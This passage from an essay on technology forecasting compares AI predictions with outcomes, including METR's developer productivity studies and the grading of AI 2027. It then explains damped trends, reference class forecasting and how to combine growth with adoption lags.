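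The biggest limitation is that a forecast based on task length could be right about programming and still too optimistic about most office work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reported acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by rewarding success. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

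### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR also ran the best-known experiment on whether AI makes people faster at their jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited sixteen programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, the equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools. The measure was

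S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

| Who estimated or measured | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| The experiment | +19% |

The programmers expected a job that took an hour without AI to take 46 minutes with it, but it took about 71. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but a saving as large as anybody predicted is very unlikely. The likely causes included that the programmers already knew their projects well, that those projects were large and complex, and that AI's suggestions were often unreliable. Earlier experiments had found savings of up to 56%, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server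 from scratch. The experts who forecast this study's result may have generalised from tasks that left out most of what makes real programming slow.

Even after doing the work, the programmers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had in fact slowed them down. Surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them, including surveys of scientists, could therefore be wrong about even the direction of the effect.

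METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI saved the original programmers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

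If the true saving was around 18% by late 2025, the programmers' forecast of 24% was less than a year early. That would fit a short lag, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish an 18% saving from none.

For its latest study, METR avoided the problem by giving everyone AI and asking them all to make a program for training a model run faster. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, also from Anthropic. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot compares two models on one easily measured task, so it doesn't show how much either helps in a normal week. Still, a difference that large makes it risky to use the early 2025 experiment as a guide to the present.

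Faster programmers don't necessarily make a company faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the software company Faros AI had gathered by May 2026 from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than the gains. Here too, the bottleneck seems to have moved from writing code to checking it.

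### Predictions about work

Forecasts of what AI will do in the workplace have mostly come from people who sell it. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did become common in programming during 2025, but they were still rare in most other jobs at the end of the year. The Faros records suggest that the change in software companies' output was real but mixed.

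In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true at Anthropic, but for the world as a whole the prediction was much too optimistic. METR noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, made about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. AI's total share must be higher, because other companies' tools also wrote code and people often submit AI-written code under their own names, but nothing suggests that it was near 90%.

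Amodei may have generalised from an unusual workplace. The people who build a technology adopt it first and have the most reason to solve its problems, so the lag is shortest for them. By the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled how much each researcher there could get done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

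Another of Amodei's predictions can't be scored yet, because the period it covers ends in 2030. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Both deadlines have now passed, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. AI became very good at finding particular diseases on scans, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals still need somebody to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Forecasts about the use of AI can evidently be too optimistic over ten years as well as over one.

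At least one forecast about the use of AI was too low. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. Cotra expected the combined yearly revenue of leading AI companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but by the survey's count it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that the starting figure should have been closer to $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew almost fivefold, and her forecast of nearly fourfold growth was only a little too pessimistic.

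A company can buy AI for all of its staff in an afternoon, but learning to use it well takes longer, so revenue can grow quickly while the technology's effects stay small. The revenue forecast is therefore more like forecasts of test scores than predictions about jobs, although the revenue and job forecasts are both about AI in use.

### Scoring AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast of AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI takes over programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year.

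In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress that year had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though the figure depends on the method of averaging. Weighting each category of prediction equally gave 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The largest surprise was on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of programming problems. The scenario had AI solving 85% of them by mid-2025, but the best score by that summer was about 75%. Forecasters who expected very fast progress had therefore been too optimistic about this test only a few months ahead.

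Forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 contests underestimated AI test scores, but by 2025 many people who followed AI closely knew this and had raised their expectations. Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on what is being forecast, who is forecasting, and what they have learned.

By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that events had moved ahead of part of the scenario. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to three times as fast being plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI alone, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive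 version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

The scenario therefore expected too much of its first nine months and, on this estimate, too little of its nineteenth month. That resembles Kurzweil's pattern, but the first error concerns test scores and similar milestones, while the second concerns the speed of research. The second error is also much less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the speed-up was really 1.3, the scenario did not underestimate it.

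*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of task that AI completes in the companies' own work with an 80% success rate. The scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios look less extreme when expressed as delays. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take eighteen months at METR's current rate, so AI would be doing at OpenAI what it could do on METR's tasks eighteen months earlier. But Naam found that the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will grow, and forecasters can't correct for it by assuming a fixed lag. The comparison is also weakened by Naam's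 having estimated METR's figures for these models from their scores on an index of other tests.

An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged that, as of mid-2026, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind. That prediction was about competition between companies and countries, so trends in computing power or test scores could not have settled it.

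### Will the delay last?

People who accept all of these figures still disagree about what comes next. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's effects would take decades, as electricity's did.

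If they are right, people will keep overestimating AI's effects for many years, even while its scores on checkable tests meet or beat expectations. AI should also continue to do better on tasks whose results a computer can check than on those that need judgement. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

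Lifland and colleagues expect AI itself to shorten the delays. They now think an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all office work will exist before 2028. In that case, today's forecasts of AI's use at work would soon go from too optimistic to too pessimistic, because each improvement in research would bring the next one sooner.

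Their dates come from several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. One extrapolates how much more productive AI developers say they have become, and gives mid-2028. Lifland and his co-authors accept that such reports may be too hopeful, and METR's first experiment is a good reason to think so. The other methods rely less on impressions but heavily on one redacted estimate of research speed at one company. Their dates also change quickly, and another surprise could easily move them again. When they graded the scenario in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming, an earlier milestone, was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

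The two groups are partly forecasting different things. AI that can do all office work could exist in 2028 while most offices still work much as they do now, in which case both groups would be right. They disagree more directly about research. Lifland's group expects AI to take over choosing what to investigate, but METR's staff and Kapoor's reviewers found AI lacking in this kind of judgement in 2026. We would therefore learn more from repeating their tests in 2027 than from another doubling in the length of programming tasks AI can complete.

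They also disagree about how firm the remaining bottlenecks are. Kapoor and his co-authors use drug development as an example. They ask whether simulations and new rules could shorten clinical trials, which would require decisions by regulators, doctors and patients. If much more capable AI arrived in 2027 and drug trials still took as long in 2030, that would count in favour of their view, however well AI had done in the laboratory.

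## How to correct for both errors

A forecaster who leaves out a lag expects things too soon, and one who draws straight lines expects distant things too late. The lag and the doubling time are separate facts about a technology, so no single adjustment to the final answer can correct both mistakes. It is safer to correct each one where it enters the forecast, in this order:

1. Name the quantity, its starting level and the event.
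2. Forecast the component's performance, a working system and widespread use separately.
3. Extend the component's trend on a logarithmic scale, with error bounds.
4. List the missing steps and the alternative routes.
5. Take the lag from a reference class of similar past cases.
6. Combine the ranges for growth and lag.
7. Record the signed error and update.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, but mostly on construction projects, business data and general-knowledge questions.

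### Naming the event and splitting it up

In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources that researchers later found gave figures for other years. A forecaster should therefore also name the source to check the forecast against, and choose one that is likely to still exist.

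A battery that stores twice as much energy might work in a laboratory perhaps decades before half of new cars use it, with the first such car going on sale somewhere in between. There is some evidence that forecasting these stages separately helps. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes three experiments in which people estimated very uncertain quantities, such as how many pieces of mail the US Postal Service handled in a year. When people estimated the parts and the researchers multiplied them together, the typical error fell by 36%, 50% and 67%.

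Splitting also helps when different causes drive the parts. Road deaths rise as people drive more and fall as cars and roads get safer, so it makes sense to extrapolate miles driven and deaths per mile separately. Armstrong and two co-authors tried this on twelve series, including accidents and computer sales. Splitting cut errors by 60% for the nine series where they had reason to expect an improvement. A component's performance and the number of people who use it also have different causes. But splitting is useful only if the forecaster knows more about the parts than about the whole.

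### Full trends and damped trends

Extrapolations of numerical trends have done better than expert opinion, and a forecaster who calculates doublings doesn't have to judge a curve by eye. The error bounds matter as much as the trend line. Suppose a component's performance doubles every four years, the record contains twenty yearly changes, and a typical yearly shock is 10%. If shocks partly carry over into the next year, as Lafond and colleagues assume, a forecast twelve years ahead has a standard error of a factor of about 1.7, or three years of progress. The component could easily become eight times as good in nine years or fifteen, rather than the expected twelve.

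Lafond and colleagues extend the whole trend. Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to be conservative, which often means damping the trend so that each year adds less growth than the one before. In a common form of damping, the forecaster chooses a number φ slightly below 1 and predicts that the logarithm of performance will grow over t years by

g × (φ + φ² + … + φᵗ),

where g is its current yearly growth. The table uses the same four-year doubling time and a φ of 0.9.

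| Year | Full trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 64 | 4.2 |

Damping hardly changes the forecast for next year, but it greatly changes the long-term forecast. The damped forecast never rises above 4.8 times the present level, so it would never reach an eightfold gain.

In the ten studies that Armstrong and colleagues reviewed, damping erratic trends reduced errors by about 5% on average. The gains were much larger when known causes opposed the trend. Ignoring such trends altogether cut errors by 43% on average in forecasts six years or eighteen quarters ahead. But these series included product sales, Chinese epidemics and US Navy staffing, and none of the tests covered decades of technical progress. For horizons longer than the historical record, the only comparison used first-year sales of new drugs. Armstrong and colleagues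 write that they found no study in which following their guidelines harmed accuracy, yet they describe one in which a statistical model of experts' judgements did worse than the experts.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Armstrong and colleagues make an exception for consistent long-term trends with strong and lasting causes. Their example is Moore's law, which they expected to keep producing large improvements. Lafond and colleagues warn that their records came from published examples of falling costs and probably overrepresent successes. A forecaster can't assume that a technology that looks promising today will be one of those successes.

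Forecasters can reasonably extend the full trend when the record is at least as long as the forecast period, growth has been steady, and its causes are still at work. Damping the trend makes more sense when the record is short or erratic, investment is falling, a physical limit is close, or most customers already have the product. One technology may need both treatments. For example, solar panels kept getting cheaper roughly in line with their past trend, while the growth of solar generation slowed.

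When the case is unclear, a forecaster can average the two forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues found that averaging different extrapolation methods reduced errors by 15% on average in five studies. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts for year twelve gives a gain of about fivefold. But if the uncertainty is about whether the trend will stop, reporting both outcomes with a probability for each is more honest, because a fivefold gain may be less likely than either.

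### Missing steps and other routes

People forecast a little better when they think about what could go wrong. In a 1985 study that Armstrong and colleagues describe, students predicted how their job search would go over the next nine months. Those who wrote down why they might not get what they wanted were generally more accurate. In an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions, giving one reason against an answer reduced errors by only 4%.

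For each missing step, the forecaster should ask whether anyone is working on a substitute. If every route needs a step that may prove impossible, the forecast should include a chance that the event never happens. Steps that will only take time are part of the lag. A list of missing steps is a poor way to estimate the total lag, though, because it will probably be incomplete.

### Reference class forecasting

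Reference class forecasting bases a forecast on the outcomes of similar past projects, whose finishing dates include the time taken by problems nobody had listed. The method grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. Psychologists call planners' usual focus on their own project the inside view, and looking at how similar projects turned out the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

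Kahneman often told a story about a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known this history when he made his own estimate but had not thought to use it.

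Britain's Department for Transport made the method official in 2004, when it published *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), which gave percentages, called uplifts, for planners to add to their cost estimates. The uplifts for roads came from 172 completed projects. Half of these had overrun by no more than 15%, and 80% had overrun by no more than 32%. Planners who wanted an 80% chance of keeping a road estimated at £100 million within budget therefore had to ask for £132 million. For rail, the uplift for the same chance was 57%.

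The uplifts now depend on how far planning has got. These are from the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), a version it has since replaced.

| Type of project | First outline | Developed outline | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |

Forecasters should use the whole distribution of past overruns, because the average can hide its shape. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) draws on cost records for 5,303 IT projects. The average overrun was 42%, but the median was zero, because a minority of projects had very large overruns. Adding 42% to every cost forecast would make most of them too high and still leave forecasts for the projects with the largest overruns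 far too low.

For technology forecasts, delays matter more than costs. In a set of 133 rail projects, the median project took 20% longer than planned, and one in five took more than 61% longer. A similar project planned to take five years has about an 80% chance of being finished within eight.

Flyvbjerg accepts that it is harder to find a reference class for new technologies, which rarely have many precedents, although Oxford Global Projects thinks that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough. One solution is to use different classes for different parts of a project, as the Department for Transport often recommends. For example, a new kind of nuclear reactor may have no close precedent, but forecasters can compare its licensing and construction with those of the many large power stations already built.

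*Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2021) used interviews with 76 project managers to study what makes projects similar. All the cases in a reference class should at least start and end at the same kind of event, such as a laboratory result and a first sale. The class should also include failures. If the curriculum expert had remembered only the teams that finished, he would have missed a 40% chance that his own team would never finish.

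### Whether it improves estimates

The most direct evidence comes from *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016). The paper uses data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the usual alternatives, such as simulating many random outcomes or extrapolating from a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

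Oxford Global Projects reviewed this study and others, of dams, wind farms and 420 buildings in Turkey, and also found that the method improved estimates. But it concluded that the method beats others only if there are enough similar past projects and the new project is large enough. The firm holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it has an interest in the method's success.

Results from practice are harder to interpret. The Department for Transport reported, in a note on research into British rail projects, that costs rose by only 7% on average once estimates included the uplifts and contingencies then in use. However, nobody knows how the same projects would have done without the uplifts.

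The first recorded use of the uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh. In 2004 the company promoting Tram Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risks and optimism, making about £320 million. According to Flyvbjerg, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the official uplifts to the base cost and found that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The firm warned that these figures were probably still too low because planning was at an early stage.

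The city later combined parts of two planned lines, so we can't use the outcome to test Arup's figures. The shortened line still cost about £836 million, against an initial budget of £545 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. The Herald reports that the public inquiry criticised the promoter for not following the guidance on optimism when it prepared its business cases. Flyvbjerg had anticipated that people who understate costs to win funding would not want a more accurate method, so he recommended independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

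Some critics object to the method itself. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of one public project that used reference class forecasting to set its budget, argues that biases are an unavoidable part of estimating and that trying to remove them is futile. Actuaries told Britain's infrastructure commission that large allowances for optimism bias distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), the review panel called estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects".

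The panel's objection is a good argument against giving every project the same percentage. It is a weaker argument against the outside view, since the panel also wants better evidence on how past estimates compared with outcomes. A forecaster can start from the reference class and then adjust for a real difference, such as a product that doesn't need the medical trials that delayed earlier ones. When asked whether his team was better than the others, the curriculum expert said it was slightly below average, which shows why the difference should be specific.

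### Counting a delay twice

An uplift works only on the kind of estimate it was calculated from. Oxford Global Projects calculated overruns from base costs, which exclude any allowance for risk. If Arup had added 57% to the promoter's £320 million estimate instead of the base cost, it would have counted some risks twice and arrived at about £500 million.

The Department for Transport tells planners to estimate the risks in two ways, by valuing each identified risk and by applying the uplift, but to report only one total. A large gap between the two totals may mean that the planners have misunderstood the project.

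Technology forecasters can also count delays twice. Suppose similar products took five years to get from the laboratory to the market. Those five years already include the usual delays, so a forecaster who adds 28%, the average schedule overrun for rail and IT projects, will get 6.4 years and be too pessimistic. Adding two years for safety approval would also be wrong if the earlier products needed approval too. Adding 28% makes sense when the forecast starts from a company's own schedule and that schedule has no allowance for delay.

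Two estimates of the same lag can be averaged. Oxford Global Projects recommends combining the inside and outside views, and Armstrong and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from different methods reduced errors by about 12%. If a list of steps adds up to three years and a reference class suggests five, a forecaster could therefore estimate a lag of four years. Adding the two to get eight would count the same lag twice.

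### A worked case

Suppose a component's performance per dollar doubles every four years, and each improvement reaches users five years after it appears in the laboratory. If users need k times what the component can do today, they will have it after

T = 5 + 4 × log₂(k)

years. A straight line at today's rate, without the lag, gives (k − 1)/0.173 years, because performance is now growing by 17.3% of its present level a year.

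| Gain needed | Straight line, no lag | Exponential, no lag | Exponential with lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 years | 2.3 years | 7.3 years |
| Threefold | 11.5 years | 6.3 years | 11.3 years |
| Eightfold | 40 years | 12 years | 17 years |

The straight-line forecast is more than four years early for the small gain and 23 years late for the large one. It is almost exactly right for a threefold gain because its two errors nearly cancel out. The exponential forecast without a lag is five years early for every gain.

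Whether to add the lag depends on the starting level. Users now have what the component could do five years ago, which is 42% of its present performance. Products follow the same curve as the component, five years later, so users will have a product 1.5 times as good as the one they use today in 2.3 years. Adding the lag to that forecast would make it five years too pessimistic.

All of these dates are for when a working product goes on sale. A forecast of widespread use would need to add a lag based on how long earlier products of the same kind took to spread.

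### Ranges instead of fixed numbers

Nobody knows the doubling time or the lag exactly. Suppose performance has a 50% chance of doubling every four years, a 25% chance of doubling every three, and a 25% chance of doubling every six. Suppose also that half of similar products took about five years to reach users, a quarter took three, and a quarter took ten. The three doubling times and three lags, assumed to be independent, give nine combinations. Each cell gives the number of years from now until the 1.5-fold gain, then the number until the eightfold gain.

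| Doubling time | Lag of 3 years (25%) | Lag of 5 years (50%) | Lag of 10 years (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (25%) | 4.8 and 12 | 6.8 and 14 | 11.8 and 19 |
| 4 years (50%) | 5.3 and 15 | 7.3 and 17 | 12.3 and 22 |
| 6 years (25%) | 6.5 and 21 | 8.5 and 23 | 13.5 and 28 |

The median dates are still 7.3 years for the small gain and 17 years for the large one. Without the earliest and latest combinations, which each have a one in sixteen chance, the small gain arrives after 5.3 to 12.3 years and the large one after 14 to 23. The straight line's dates of 2.9 and 40 years are outside even the full ranges. Year-to-year shocks would widen the ranges.

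A forecaster can also use the table to decide what to investigate. Replacing the shortest lag with the longest delays both gains by seven years. Replacing the fastest growth with the slowest delays the small gain by less than two years and the large gain by nine. Someone forecasting the next few years should therefore study how long similar products took to reach the market, while someone planning for the 2040s should spend at least as much time studying whether the trend will last.

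Treating growth and lag as independent is again a strong assumption. If a shortage of money would both slow research and delay products, slow growth and long lags will tend to occur together. If they always did, the chance that the eightfold gain takes 28 years would rise from 6% to 25%.

The ranges still assume that the gain will come eventually. If there is a 15% chance that the component will stop improving before it is eight times as good, the median wait rises from 17 years to 19, and the chance that users have the gain within 23 years falls from 94% to 80%. That chance can never exceed 85%, however long the forecast period, so there is no date by which the gain is 90% likely.

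### Recording errors and updating

A forecaster should score the component and the lag separately, because a record of only whether the product arrived on time doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong. If the component improved on schedule but the product was three years late, the forecast lag was too short, and there is no reason to change the doubling time. The record should also include a simple comparison forecast, such as one that assumes the current trend continues. Open Philanthropy found that old forecasts seldom came with one, which makes it hard to tell a skilled forecaster from someone who answered easy questions.

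Early results should change a forecast, but usually by less than people expect. Suppose that after six years the component is only twice as good as it was at the start, when a four-year doubling time implied 2.8 times. The doubling time could be six years, or it could be four years with a run of bad luck. If yearly shocks are typically 10% and partly carry over from one year to the next, these two doubling times are now about equally likely, and three years is very unlikely. With a five-year lag, the eightfold gain would reach users in year 19 if the component doubles every four years from now on, or in year 23 if it doubles every six, instead of in year 17 as first forecast.

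A forecaster's past errors can reveal a habit of being too optimistic or too pessimistic, but only after many forecasts. Someone who has been too optimistic about three products in a row may have left out the same step each time, or may have had bad luck. Looking for a missing step is more useful than adding the average error to the next forecast, because the next product may not need that step.

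### Moving near dates later and far dates earlier

A simpler correction, which a reader might take from Kurzweil or Amara, is to move near dates later and far dates earlier. Both changes are in the right direction for the straight-line forecasts in the worked case, but the rule doesn't specify how large they should be or where the near future ends. In the worked case, the straight line goes from too early to too late at about eleven years. For the sensor with a three-year lag and a two-year doubling time, it did so at 6.4 years. A straight-line forecast that something will happen in year eight should therefore move later in the worked case and earlier for the sensor.

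The shortcut does most harm to a forecast that somebody has already corrected. In the worked case, the right correction multiplies the straight line's near date by about 2.5 and its far date by about 0.42. If a second person applies the same multipliers again, the 1.5-fold gain moves from 7.3 years to almost 19, and the eightfold gain from 17 years to about seven. The component would then be eight times as good more than eleven years before it was 1.5 times as good, which is impossible.

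A half-corrected forecast is harder to spot. Someone who has learned to think in doublings but forgets the lag will expect the eightfold gain in twelve years. That date should be five years later, but the shortcut moves distant dates earlier, so it would make the error worse. One should therefore find out how someone made a forecast before adjusting it.

Moving far dates earlier is also a mistake if the trend stops. Suppose the component stops improving in year 8, when it is four times as good as today. Users get the fourfold gain in year 13 but never get the eightfold one. The straight line's forecast of 40 years for the eightfold gain was already too early, and moving it to 17 years increases the error.

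Moving near dates later doesn't work well for test scores, because there is almost no lag to add. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were far too pessimistic about scores on the MATH test less than a year ahead, and moving their dates later to allow for hype would have made their forecasts even less accurate. Forecasts of test scores further ahead can be too optimistic, because a model that gets every question right will still score below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.
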